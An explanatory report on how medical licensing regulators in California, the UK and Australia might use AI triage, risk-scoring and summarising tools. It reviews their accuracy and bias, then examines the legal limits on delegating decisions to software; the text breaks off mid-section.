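# Keeping Human Decision Authority When Regulators Use AI in Professional Licensing and Discipline

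## Who decides whether a professional may practise, and where does AI enter?

Professional licensing is public control over who may do certain kinds of work. A statute reserves medicine, nursing, law or another occupation to people who hold a licence or whose names appear on a register. It gives a regulator (a licensing board, council, college or agency) the power to admit people to the profession and discipline them. A professional here is anyone who holds or seeks a licence.

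Regulators can now use AI tools to sort complaints, estimate risk, condense files and draft text. Statutes give decision authority, the legal power to make a particular decision, to boards, panels and office-holders, not to these tools. Those who hold it may delegate its exercise to staff within legal limits. The named decision-maker is the identified person or panel that holds the authority in a case and answers for the result. The open question is whether that person or panel still decides once software has sorted, scored or shortened the material.

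The examples here are the Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines doctors in that state, and the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors across the UK. Other places divide the work differently. In Pennsylvania, for example, the Department of State's legal staff screen complaints for 29 boards and commissions, which then decide on discipline and must approve any settlement.

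### Getting a licence and keeping it

An applicant in California submits forms, a fee and documents from medical schools and training programmes to the medical licensing board. According to O'Connor (2023), the board's chief of licensing, a staff reviewer checks the file, emails the applicant a list of anything missing, and sends the complete application for a final quality check before the licence is issued. The board also receives the results of state and federal criminal-record checks and, under the provision in Legalfina's *Section § 2080*, determines whether the applicant is subject to denial.

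An application leaves the ordinary review process if the applicant has a criminal or disciplinary record or had trouble during postgraduate training. Managers review it first, followed by a specialised analyst and then a group of senior staff and lawyers, who can ask for a competency or psychological evaluation. They may offer a probationary licence. If the applicant accepts, a panel of board members votes on the offer electronically. An applicant who refuses the offer is denied a licence and can appeal. Few applications get that far, so the person who decides is usually an employee. In the fiscal year 2021–22, the board received 10,834 applications, issued 9,843 licences, denied 12 applications and granted 14 probationary licences.

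At the General Medical Council (GMC), this authority belongs to the Registrar, the statutory officer who maintains the registers and can delegate many powers to Assistant Registrars. Most doctors who qualified outside the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland must pass a two-part examination before they can register. According to the GMC's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026), 59.8% of the 14,315 candidates for the second part passed, and the GMC granted 24,812 applications for first entry to the register.

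Doctors renew their licences through revalidation, which requires them to show every five years that they still meet the GMC's standards. A responsible officer, a senior doctor who oversees others at their place of work, recommends an outcome and the GMC decides. In 2025, the GMC received 43,824 recommendations, decided 99% of them within five working days, and withdrew 1,319 licences from doctors who failed to revalidate. The GMC already relies on someone else's recommendation to make decisions on this scale, but that person is a doctor with statutory duties.

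### From complaint to sanction

Discipline begins with a complaint from a patient, relative, employer or public agency, or sometimes an anonymous writer. Triage is the first decision about which complaints to close, which to investigate and which need urgent action.

In California, an analyst in the medical board's Central Complaint Unit checks whether a complaint is within the board's jurisdiction, whether it needs immediate investigation and whether it concerns treatment (Medical Board of California, *Complaint Process*). *Business and Professions Code section 2220.08* (Public.Law) requires one or more medical experts to review most quality-of-care complaints before a field office investigates them. Since January 2025, the board has also offered complainants an interview before it closes a quality-of-care complaint (Medical Board of California, 2025).

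Some triage rules exist in writing. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Complaint Prioritization and Referral Guidelines for Professional Boards/Bureaus* set out four categories:

- Category 1 (urgent) covers imminent or continuing danger, such as a licensee whose impaired practice caused death or great bodily injury. It also takes in complaints with significant media coverage.
- Category 2 (high) covers gross negligence or incompetence with equally grave results but no crime.
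- Category 3 covers general negligence with minor or potential harm.
- Category 4 covers matters such as misleading advertising and missed continuing education.

*Business and Professions Code section 328* (Public.Law) exempts the Medical Board from following these categories. The Board instead has a statutory order of priority that puts doctors who represent the greatest threat of harm first (reprinted in Medical Board of California, 2023, meeting papers).

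Software can partly apply rules like these. For example, a program can identify a complaint about an undisplayed licence number. But the distinction between the two highest categories often depends on whether the conduct was criminal, and at triage nobody has established what the conduct was.

At the General Medical Council (GMC), Assistant Registrars make the triage decision by applying a threshold test from rule 4 of its procedural rules, which asks whether the concern raises a question of impaired fitness to practise. Fitness to practise is the UK term for whether a professional is safe and suitable to work without restriction, and for the process that decides it. The GMC's *Guidance for decision makers on deciding whether an investigation is needed* (2025) lists seven kinds of misconduct that will generally meet the test, including sexual assault, violence, dishonesty and gross negligence;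 low-level rudeness generally will not. If the papers don't settle the question, staff can make a provisional enquiry, a short search for specific missing information. The GMC's *New GMC guidance to ensure greater clarity and consistency* recast the decision as three questions, starting with how serious the concern is.

Investigators then collect records, statements and expert opinions. In California, a Deputy Attorney General decides whether the case can meet the legal standard and, if so, drafts the formal charges, known as an accusation. In the UK, the GMC writes to the doctor with the allegations and evidence and invites comments, as MDDUS's *Guidance on GMC investigations* describes. Two case examiners, one medically qualified and one lay, then decide whether to close the case, settle it with a warning or agreed restrictions, or send it to a hearing. Case examiners made 679 such decisions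 in 2025, sending 184 cases to a tribunal and closing 309 with no action.

Some risks require action before a hearing. In California, an administrative law judge can summarily suspend a licence at the medical board's request, according to *What is the Medical Board of California*, a guide from the law firm Lawyers in Lafayette. In the UK, an interim orders tribunal decides whether to suspend a doctor, without ruling on whether the allegations are true. Of 350 cases in 2025, these tribunals suspended the doctor in 55 and imposed conditions in 229.

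The two systems differ most at the final hearing. In California, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision. A panel of the board then adopts the proposal or reduces or increases the penalty. Surrendered licences, automatic revocations and default decisions do not go to a panel. In the UK, a medical practitioners tribunal, run separately from the GMC's investigators, hears and decides the case. Tribunals concluded 160 cases in 2025, striking off 48 doctors and suspending 68.

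Professionals in both systems can challenge the result in court. The GMC can also appeal if it thinks a tribunal's decision does not protect the public enough. A government statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) proposes that the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, could also ask for specific case examiner decisions to be revised.

### The caseload

The attraction of AI is easiest to see at triage, where the number of cases is rising quickly. The General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) reports that the GMC triaged 13,465 concerns about doctors in 2025, up 25% from 10,769 in 2024 and the largest yearly rise in 20 years. It closed 12,146 of them, which the GMC's *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors* describes as not meeting the legal threshold for a full investigation. It opened 997 investigations, referred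 291 concerns to employers or responsible officers, and had 31 provisional enquiries still running. Since 2020, triage decisions have grown by about 60% and the register by 22%. The GMC does not fully understand the reasons, and other regulators report similar rises.

Of roughly 2,700 additional concerns in 2025, the GMC closed about 2,600 and investigated about 90. But the law requires it to consider every concern, and triage typically takes 11 weeks.

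Members of the public raised 10,717 of the 13,465 concerns, but only 223 of the 997 investigations came from them. About 2% of the public's concerns led to an investigation, compared with 28% of everyone else's. A model trained on this record could learn to rank concerns by who sent them rather than by how serious they are.

In *Commenting on the GMC's 2025 Fitness to Practise statistics report* (2026), Sarah Townley of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, welcomed the early closures but questioned whether the system should be "so bogged down" with complaints nowhere near the threshold. American boards are under pressure too. California's board received 9,707 complaints in 2024–25, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which took the figure from the board's annual report. In September 2026, Fischer's *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients* covered a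 report that found the Arizona board was endangering patients by handling complaints too slowly.

### Five kinds of AI output

A regulator could use an AI tool at almost any of these stages, but the tool's output matters more than its product label. The table lists five kinds of output and places where a regulator could use each. It does not cover how accurate the tools are.

| Output | What the official receives | Where it could enter |
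|---|---|---|
| Flag | A mark on a person, file or event that calls for attention | A mismatch in an applicant's documents; a possible urgent complaint at triage |
| Risk score | A ranking, or an estimated chance of a defined outcome such as a further complaint | The order of the triage queue; the choice of cases to put forward for interim suspension |
| Recommendation | A proposed decision or next step | "Close" or "investigate" at triage; a proposed outcome for case examiners |
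| Summary | A shortened version of the file | Papers for medical experts, case examiners or a board panel |
| Draft reasons | Text that explains a decision, ready for signature | Closure letters; case examiner decisions; written decisions after a hearing |

Flags, scores and recommendations look like advice, and an official who distrusts one can set it aside and read the file. Draft reasons are harder to set aside. If the AI has already drafted the reasons for closing a complaint, an official who agrees only has to sign them, but one who wants to investigate has to write something new.

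A summary can influence a decision by selecting what the decision-maker reads, although it proposes nothing and so can seem the most harmless of the five. Under the GMC's triage guidance, an apparent series of errors counts towards an investigation, and so may an earlier, similar complaint that the GMC closed as too slight on its own. If the summary omits the earlier complaint, the Assistant Registrar sees one isolated lapse. Under the same guidance, a patient's death does not in itself indicate any error by the doctor, but a summary that opens with the death and leaves the known risks of the treatment to the last line encourages the reader to infer one. In either case, every sentence of the summary could be accurate, and it could still move the decision as far as a high or low score would.

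How much this matters depends on what else the decision-maker reads. In its own account, the California board says panel members must read the entire hearing record when they increase a penalty, but it mentions no such duty when they adopt the judge's proposal or reduce the penalty. At a 2021 meeting, a member of the public commented that members see only the papers they get from the executive director unless they ask for more, according to the minutes (Medical Board of California, 2021). She was recounting a conversation with a staff member, and her comment is not the board's description of its practice.

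So officials already depend on condensed material, and the people who prepare it also leave things out. But a flaw in a summarising tool can reach well beyond one careless investigator's caseload, because it can recur in every file the tool processes.

### What is at stake in a mistake

Each decision involves a tension between a professional's livelihood and public safety. Californian law makes protecting the public paramount wherever it conflicts with other interests. It also protects the professional by requiring clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, before the board can impose discipline.

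A false positive is a harmless case that a tool or a person marks as serious. It can put a competent doctor through months of investigation, perhaps under interim restrictions. A false negative is a serious case marked as harmless, and it can leave a dangerous doctor at work. How often each occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are serious. The nearest public figure for the GMC is the 7% of concerns that it investigated, though that measures the GMC's own decisions and not the true number of dangerous doctors.

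If the GMC wrongly closes a serious concern at triage, far fewer people will later look at the case than if it wrongly investigates a doctor. In an investigation, case examiners will look at the evidence, and a tribunal and a court may do so later. When a concern is closed at triage, the GMC has normally not told the doctor or the employer about it, and under the 2025 guidance it does not apply the threshold test afresh if the complainant simply restates the concern.

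## What AI tools have regulators tried, and how reliable are their outputs?

Researchers have published few tests of AI in professional discipline, and the fullest concerns triage. A team based at Royal Holloway, University of London, built software to read complaints about nurses and midwives. The UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), the Texas Board of Nursing, and the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) supplied cases and staff, and the US National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) paid for the work. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making*, Jago, van der Gaag and colleagues (2021) presented the software as a prototype to support the case managers who assess complaints, not to replace them.

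Other research scores the professional rather than the complaint, estimating how likely that person is to receive another complaint. Both kinds of tool predate current language models.

### The nursing-complaints tool

A case manager uploaded a complaint to a secure website and received a prediction of whether the case was high or low risk, with a probability. Below the prediction, the site listed the three most similar past complaints, with the risk level staff had given each, and the three rules in the regulator's code that seemed most relevant. The designers left a space for the case manager's own rating.

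The risk prediction came from an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs a further model combines. *Supporting Complaints Investigation for Nursing and Midwifery Regulatory Agencies* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the UK version, which had five models. Two used boosting, which adds up many weak rules, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. The third was a neural network that picks up short patterns of words, and the fourth was BERT, a language model from 2018. The fifth used only background information, such as the status of the case and who had complained, and not the text of the complaint. A statistical formula then weighted and combined the five results.

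The software found similar cases by shortlisting ten past complaints that shared distinctive words with the new one, then using BERT to rank them by meaning. Comparing every sentence took too long, so the team compared summaries instead. The language model T5, which writes summaries in new sentences, drew mostly on the first few sentences of each complaint and missed much of the useful information. The team chose a simpler program that copies out one to three representative sentences. T5 is an old model by now, but here it left out material from a professional regulator's own files.

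Jago and colleagues reported a total of 5,700 cases, although the figures in their table add up to 5,550. They compared the tool's score with the baseline score from giving every case the more common label.

| Regulator | Cases | Baseline | Tool's accuracy | More frequent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMC (UK) | 1,250 | 62% | 71% | Low-risk case marked high |
| Texas Board of Nursing | 3,000 | 69% | 78% | High-risk case marked low |
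| Ahpra (Australia) | 1,300 | 65% | 65% | High-risk case marked low |

In the UK the tool got 29 cases in 100 wrong, compared with 38 for the baseline. In Texas it got 22 wrong, compared with 31. These are modest reductions in errors, of about 24% and 29%. In Australia the tool did no better than the baseline. Jago and colleagues attribute this to the Australian data. Ahpra had deleted names and dates, which broke up the sentences, and had supplied no background information. The NMC and Texas had replaced names and dates with labels, so their text still read as English. Texas had also supplied no background information, but it had sent more than twice as many cases. The three datasets differed in so many ways that it's hard to know which difference mattered most.

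In the UK results, the model that used only background information, without the text of the complaint, agreed with the NMC in 66% of cases, about halfway from the baseline to the full ensemble. BERT, which used the complaint text, agreed in 68%. So a tool can get some of its accuracy from facts that have little to do with what the nurse did. The General Medical Council's figures on who raises concerns suggest that a tool could do the same with the council's cases.

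The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. At an NCSBN symposium, van der Gaag and Jago (2024), in *An investigation into the Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, said they wanted faster screening of low-risk complaints so that staff could concentrate on dangerous ones. In Texas and Australia, the tool tended to err by marking high-risk cases as low-risk. This is the most harmful error for that use because staff would not hurry to read those cases.

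### What the case managers made of it

Between March and May 2021, 22 case managers from the three regulators each tried the tool on four cases. They gave their own view of the risk, with reasons, and judged whether the similar cases and rules were relevant. Jago and colleagues report positive comments on the tool's usefulness and ease of use.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report less favourable scores from the first five testers, all at the NMC. Out of five, the testers gave the website 4.4 for usability and 4.2 for speed, but its risk predictions, highlighted words and suggested rules each averaged 2.8, and the similar cases it found averaged 1.8. For a complaint about a nurse whose breath smelled strongly of alcohol, the testers wanted to see cases of other nurses who had been drunk or unfit for work. The software instead found cases that contained words like "alcohol" or "odour",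 including some about alcohol as a disinfectant.

The highlighted words were meant to help case managers catch bad predictions. If the words made no sense, that was a warning to look at the case more carefully. The highlights were often sensible in high-risk cases, but in low-risk cases the software sometimes highlighted insignificant words, probably because it had learned to look for terms such as "injured" and "died" and had found none. To avoid confusion, the team planned to show these meaningless highlights only to the system's designers. That would also have hidden from case managers the clearest sign that a "low risk" label was based on very little.

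Nobody compared case managers who had the tool with those who did not, a comparison Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues listed as future work. Their study therefore does not measure whether the tool made decisions faster or better, and evidence on how people respond to scores has to come from experiments in other fields.

### Agreement with past rulings

"Accuracy" in these figures means agreement with the regulator's past rulings, all of which the team treated as correct. The team trained the models on some of the cases that staff had already rated, then counted how often the models reproduced the staff rating on the rest. The NMC and Texas had a few medium-risk cases, which the team counted as high-risk.

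The tool is scored on whether it matches the NMC's original decisions. If staff wrongly rated a dangerous nurse's case as low risk, the tool would be marked correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for identifying the danger. Some of the 29% of UK cases counted as errors may therefore be cases in which the tool was right and the NMC was wrong, and some of the 71% counted as correct may be shared mistakes. Only a fresh review of the files by people who did not know the original decisions could tell which cases these are.

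Uneven rulings can cause two problems. If they were erratic, depending on which case manager picked up the file, a model has no pattern to learn, and even an excellent tool will score well below 100%. If they were consistently uneven, for instance harsher on men, a model can easily learn the pattern, and doing so raises its accuracy score. The software would then apply the old bias to every new case, and a case manager who shared the bias would find the output reassuring. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that staff could notice it if gendered words kept appearing among the highlights, but staff would have to be looking for it.

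The team tested for gender bias, but the two papers report conflicting results. Jago and colleagues report that the model did not use gender in the UK cases. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured how far the model's error rates in cases that mention a particular gender differed from its overall error rates, with zero meaning no difference. The model scored 0.189 for false positives and 0.117 for false negatives, and they concluded that it was biased. Adding copies of the training cases with the genders swapped cut these scores to 0.154 and 0.080 and reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point. There was too little data to test for race or age bias.

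Today's language models are far stronger than anything in this 2021 system, and the best of them would have little trouble distinguishing a report of a drunk nurse from a mention of disinfectant. Regulators should therefore not treat 71% as the limit of what software can do. But a stronger model trained or graded on the same rulings would still learn to agree with them, and it could reproduce any bias in them more faithfully than a weak model would.

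### What regulatory staff hoped for and feared

The same project included focus groups with 28 employees of the three regulators, including managers, investigators, lawyers and data staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Professions Regulation* (van der Gaag, Jago and colleagues, 2023) reports that opinions were much the same in all three countries.

Participants were interested in AI mainly because it could reduce their workload. One said that 35 staff handled roughly 10,000 complaints a year. Participants thought that software could find comparable cases quickly, check that a file was complete and reveal trends early. One expected AI to help with "the absolute high risk and the very low risk", which were already relatively easy to identify. This expectation is realistic, but it means the tool would be most dependable on cases where case managers need the least help.

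Many participants feared that a model would make existing bias semi-permanent. In all three countries, male and Black nurses receive a disproportionate share of complaints, and participants said they had not finished cleaning up such data. They also distinguished impartiality from objectivity. They thought a fair decision depends on context and on the experience of fellow professionals, and that a rule applied identically to every case can look neutral but give an unfair result. Some worried about legal challenges if nobody could explain the algorithm's part in a decision.

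They disliked the term "artificial intelligence", preferring "decision support", and wanted named individuals to keep final authority and responsibility. Because they had little first-hand experience of AI and were talking in front of colleagues, their opinions are better evidence of what regulators would accept than of how the tools would perform.

### What 80% accuracy means in a queue of complaints

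Most of the NMC's test cases were high risk. In a real triage queue, serious cases may be a small minority, which would make a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 complaints, of which 1,000 are serious, and its tool correctly classifies 80% of the serious complaints and 80% of the harmless ones. That 10% base rate is close to the share of concerns that the General Medical Council took beyond triage in 2025.

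| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,200 | 7,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 2,600 complaints, and only 800 of them (31%) are serious. More than two flags in three are false positives, because 20% of 9,000 harmless complaints is a much bigger number than 80% of 1,000 serious ones. The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of serious cases that the tool flags and *h* for the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, is:

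share of flags that are serious = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*))

With the figures above, the tool's flags would be right 31% of the time (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). If 62% of complaints were serious, as in the NMC's test data, the same tool's flags would be right 87% of the time. If only 1% were serious, they would be right 4% of the time. A vendor's figure from one regulator's files is therefore a poor guide to how often a flag will be right at another.

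Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. A regulator that closed all 10,000 complaints unread would be correct on 90% of them, making it more accurate than the tool, but it would miss every dangerous professional.

The tool is still useful for deciding what to read first, because serious cases are three times as common in the flagged pile as in the full queue. But the 7,400 unflagged complaints include 200 serious ones, or one in 37. A case manager could read dozens of these files, find no serious cases and reasonably conclude that the tool is safe. If the regulator closed all the unflagged complaints without reading them, it would avoid nearly three-quarters of the reading but miss a fifth of the serious cases.

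Regulators can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold for a flag. Suppose a lower threshold caught 95% of the serious complaints but also flagged half of the harmless ones. The tool would miss 50 serious cases instead of 200, but it would flag 5,450 complaints, and only about one in six would be serious. Whoever sets the threshold decides for every case how many missed serious complaints to accept in order to save hours of reading, and that is a judgement about public protection.

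### Scores that predict the next complaint

In Australia, Matthew Spittal, Marie Bismark and David Studdert developed a score called PRONE (Predicted Risk of New Event), which estimates a doctor's risk of further complaints. The original version gave a doctor up to 22 points based on specialty, gender, number of previous complaints and time since the last one, according to the scoping review *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners*. The review also describes PARS, an American tool that scores doctors based on complaints about them so that institutions can identify those at higher risk.

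Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) developed the later version, PRONE-HP, in *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, using records of 715,415 professionals in 14 health professions and 39,575 complaints about them. They fitted a statistical model to 70% of the professionals and tested it on the rest. The model gives each characteristic a hazard ratio, the factor by which that characteristic multiplies the risk of a complaint. The researchers converted each ratio to points by taking its logarithm, multiplying by six and rounding. A complaint about substance use in the past year, for example, multiplies the risk by 4.2 and adds nine points.

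A 50-year-old male surgeon in a large city starts with 22 points: 16 for surgery, four for age and two for being male. Three earlier complaints add ten points, plus two if one of them came in the past year and concerned treatment. That would bring his total to 34, above the threshold of 30 that the researchers used to mark doctors as high risk.

PRONE-HP had a separate high-risk threshold for each profession. Among doctors it marked as high risk, 93.1% drew another complaint within two years, compared with 5.7% of nurses. Surgeons attracted 112 complaints per 1,000 practitioners a year and registered nurses about six, so even a reasonable ranking of nurses flags mostly people who will not receive a complaint. A 50-year-old woman nursing in a regional town reaches the nurses' threshold of nine points with no complaints against her, because she gets four points for her profession, four for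 her age and one for her location. Over the study period, 95,722 nurses reached the threshold, almost a quarter of the total.

The figure of 93% for all doctors who scored 30 or more also needs some caution, because it looks high beside the same study's survival curves. In those curves, which pool the professions, 53–54% of people who scored 30 to 34 drew a complaint within two years, as did 88–92% of those who scored 35 or more. The researchers calculated the two sets of figures by different methods, which may explain some of the gap.

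PRONE-HP identified only 17.6% of the doctors who later attracted a complaint, because Spittal and colleagues had chosen thresholds that keep false positives rare. A high score may therefore justify a closer look at a doctor, but regulators cannot use a low score to rule out future complaints.

The score predicts complaints, which may be unfounded. The data did not measure how much harm lay behind each complaint. Psychiatrists and obstetricians score highly because people complain about them often, which does not prove that they practise worse than radiologists. A score built from age, sex, specialty and history also contains no evidence about the allegation the case manager is assessing. One focus-group participant said professionals fear that the regulator will judge them by such characteristics and not by the particulars of the case.

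Spittal and colleagues suggest a limited role for the score. Each new complaint would trigger a new score, and a high score would prompt staff to read the professional's earlier files for a pattern. In *Grading pharmacists' risk of complaints to a regulator*, Morris and Spittal (2023) built a version for pharmacists from the records of the Ontario College of Pharmacists, where Morris worked. They found that pharmacists trained abroad had 1.62 times the risk of a complaint. Adding points for foreign training may improve the prediction, but if patients or colleagues complain more readily about foreigners, the regulator's scores will reflect that prejudice.

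### In use, on trial and on offer

Development studies like these are much easier to find than tools in daily use. In 2023, van der Gaag and colleagues found few reported applications in health regulation, and the clearest examples come from examinations. Some licensing bodies use computer-adaptive tests, which choose questions by algorithm and determine whether a candidate is ready to practise, with no separate human decision on each candidate. Some use proctoring software that flags suspected cheating.

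The nursing tool remained a prototype. In their 2024 talk, van der Gaag and Jago called the study a "first baby step" and said its reliability scores were "not as high as we need them to be". They claimed no copyright and invited any state board to develop the tool further.

Ahpra's data scientists had begun testing it themselves when the project ended. But Ahpra stated that it was not using AI in its regulatory functions in its answer to the Australian Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Question on notice no. 5* (2024). It mentioned the nursing study only as past research. Ahpra was adding rules on generative AI to its staff policy, and its data strategy included the principle that humans make regulatory decisions, supported by data.

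In March 2026 Ahpra published a strategy to 2031 that anticipates more complaints, as Attwooll (2026) reported in *AHPRA gears up for more notifications*. The strategy includes new "risk response tools" and a commitment to use AI to "scan online environments", but gives little further detail, according to The Medical Republic's *AHPRA vows to stamp out 'unacceptable consequences' of regulation*. The scanning is only planned, and it does not contradict the 2024 answer. Unlike a triage tool, which sorts complaints people have made, a scanner could flag a professional nobody has complained about. If only a tiny share of the material it scans is serious, most of its flags will be false.

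UK regulators are at an earlier stage, at least in public. In the Professional Standards Authority's *Let's talk about artificial intelligence and professional regulation*, its policy director, Melanie Venables, asks whether AI could help with fitness-to-practise backlogs and describes this work as early-stage. The Authority has set up a data and AI group with the regulators it oversees. The July papers for the GMC's *Council Meeting* (2026) list new contact-centre technology and a replacement finance system among its priority projects, but no AI tool for complaints, though such a list might omit smaller trials.

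American boards have many proposed uses of AI to choose from. Slides from NCSBN (2025) propose software to triage written complaints, score risk, read foreign education documents and draft letters about incomplete applications. In a talk titled *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, Sherman (2026) offered health boards "practical tools", speaking for himself and not for his employer, the Federation of State Medical Boards. Neither presentation is evidence that a board has adopted such a system.

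The NCSBN slides note that most of these uses need only a cheap subscription to a generative AI service, and they mention products such as ChatGPT for summaries and Otter.ai for meeting notes. This matters for control because a board has to buy and install a risk-scoring system, so somebody will probably ask how accurate it is, whereas an employee can start summarising files with a language model in an afternoon. The board may never test those summaries against the originals.

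The firmest refusal to use AI in decisions comes from Professional Services Review (PSR), an Australian agency that does not license anyone. It examines whether doctors and other health professionals have practised inappropriately when providing services under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. PSR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2025) said its decisions were not appropriate for AI or automated decision-making, which arguably still allowed software to advise a human. Its *Artificial Intelligence transparency statement* of February 2026 excludes that too, saying that automated systems, including AI, should not make or influence decisions under the scheme. PSR uses AI only for office work such as internal communications.

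PSR argues that its decision-makers, who are experienced medical practitioners, exercise discretion, and that automating discretion risks an improper and invalid use of power. It acknowledges the Commonwealth Ombudsman's less strict view that a well-designed system may support discretionary decisions, but considers the risk too high for its own work.

Keeping AI out of the decision may be harder than the policy suggests, because PSR does not choose its cases alone. They begin with a request from Medicare's administrators. The federal health department, which polices Medicare claims, already uses AI to manage non-compliance by health providers, and Australia's national auditor is examining whether that use is effective. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners told the auditor in its *Submission to the ANAO* (2026) that it could not see how the department uses the technology.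 If AI helps select the professionals PSR reviews, it influences the caseload before any PSR doctor opens a file.

PSR is also considering AI for managing and viewing medical records. If such a tool determines which of several thousand pages a reviewer reads first or can safely skip, PSR will have to decide whether that counts as influence.

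## Can a regulator lawfully leave a decision to software?

Professional Services Review keeps AI out of its decisions partly because it fears using its power invalidly. That fear rests on a rule, common to public law in the UK, Australia and the US, that the person or body given a power by statute must be the one to exercise it. A regulator therefore usually cannot leave a decision to software unless a statute allows it. An official will normally still sign the decision, but it is hard to say how far officials can rely on a tool before they are no longer making the decision themselves.

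The leading cases concern livestock markets, telephone networks and tax, not professional regulation. Only the tax case involved a computer.

### Delegates, officials and machines

No registrar could read every application, so the rule has exceptions. The main one is delegation. Statutes commonly let an office-holder authorise other people to decide, as the GMC's Registrar authorises Assistant Registrars.

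The other exception covers government departments. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal upheld an official's decision, made in the minister's name, to requisition a factory. The court reasoned that ministers have too many powers to exercise personally and that they answer to Parliament for their officials. The law treats the official's decision as the minister's own, so the minister does not need to delegate the power. A medical board is not a government department, so it would be safer for it to rely on a power to delegate in its own statute.

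Software fits neither exception well, because both assume a person who can weigh the case. A regulator could argue that a program is only an instrument, like a printed form, through which an authorised official acts. That description is fair if the official has already decided and the program sends the letter, but poor if nobody knows the outcome until the program produces it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority.

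### When a score becomes a rule

An official who is authorised to make a decision can still make it unlawfully by treating a guideline as binding, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. Officials with discretion may follow a guideline, and their decisions would be very inconsistent without one, but they must remain willing to depart from it when a case calls for that. Guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) identifies this risk in automated systems, which can apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that should depend on the merits of each case.

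Suppose a regulator's policy is to close complaints that score below 20 out of 100 on a risk tool. An Assistant Registrar reads a complaint that scored 12, notices that two theatre nurses have separately described the same surgeon's tremor, and opens an investigation. Here the score is a guideline. If the case-management system offers no way to investigate a complaint below 20, or if managers treat every departure as an error, the score has become a rule. The decision would then be open to challenge for fettering even if the Assistant Registrar had read the whole file, because they were not free to depart from the score.

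Some decisions leave no discretion to fetter. If a statute requires a regulator to strike off anyone convicted of a listed offence, officials only have to establish that the conviction exists and belongs to the right person. But much of licensing and discipline requires judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) lists examples, including whether a person is "fit and proper" and whether a person has "appropriate qualifications". When a bill would automate decisions, Australian Senate committees check whether those decisions are discretionary or evaluative.

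### How much must the decision-maker read?

The best-known American answer comes from a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock. An examiner had taken the testimony and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. The agencies alleged that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not considered their written arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

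In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court ruled that if the Secretary of Agriculture had set rates for livestock market agencies without considering the evidence himself, the agencies had not received the "full hearing" that the statute required. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Hearing could include reading, and subordinates could take, sift and analyse evidence, but the officer who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified them. The Secretary's order recited his "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat those words as proof. Otherwise, a regulator could meet the requirement simply by claiming to have met it.

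This leaves room for AI that summarises or organises a file. But the Court had in mind "competent subordinates", and a board that has never compared its tool's summaries with the original documents would struggle to show that the tool is competent. The Court also did not specify how much of the underlying evidence the officer must examine personally. A panel member who reads a summary and checks the disputed passages in the transcript has a much better claim to have appraised the evidence than one who reads only the summary.

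The ruling interpreted only one federal statute, and state boards have their own statutes. The Court also distinguished proceedings that resemble a trial from ordinary executive action, so the ruling is more relevant to a disciplinary hearing than to triage.

The Court later made the duty hard to enforce. *Morgan v. United States* (1938) held the 1933 order void because the Secretary had not provided a full hearing. He issued a new order in 1939, which the agencies also challenged. The trial court let them question him about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. His answers showed that he had handled the record much as a judge would. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed the questioning. Courts do not examine how a judge reached a conclusion, and the Court thought administrators deserved the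 same respect.

This protection is justified because, without it, every professional who lost a case could call the board members as witnesses and test their knowledge of the file. Few officials would have passed such a test on the stockyards record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits.

Suppose a panel receives a 600-page record and an AI-generated recommendation to revoke a doctor's licence. One member reads everything, but the others read only the first page of the recommendation and vote in favour. The panel's order states that it considered the full record. Under a statute like the one in the 1936 case, the doctor has a strong argument that the panel failed in its duty. But under the 1941 ruling, the doctor ordinarily cannot ask the members what they read, and would need other evidence, such as minutes or an email.

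The software might supply that evidence if it logs how long each member had the file open. It is uncertain whether a court would look at the log. In its 1941 ruling, the Supreme Court objected to questions about the "manner and extent" of the Secretary's study, and a log of reading times would provide much the same information without calling a witness.

Boards adopted other people's recommendations long before AI. In California, a panel adopts a proposal from a judge who has heard the witnesses, so at least one person with legal responsibilities has weighed the evidence, even if the panel reads the proposal quickly. If software writes the recommendation and the panel only skims it, no person has weighed the evidence.

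### A vendor's tool

Many regulators will buy their tools from a company, and American law is stricter about delegating to outsiders than to staff. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of the established telephone networks new competitors could use. It had to consider whether competitors would be "impaired" without access. For some parts, the FCC left much of that decision to state commissions.

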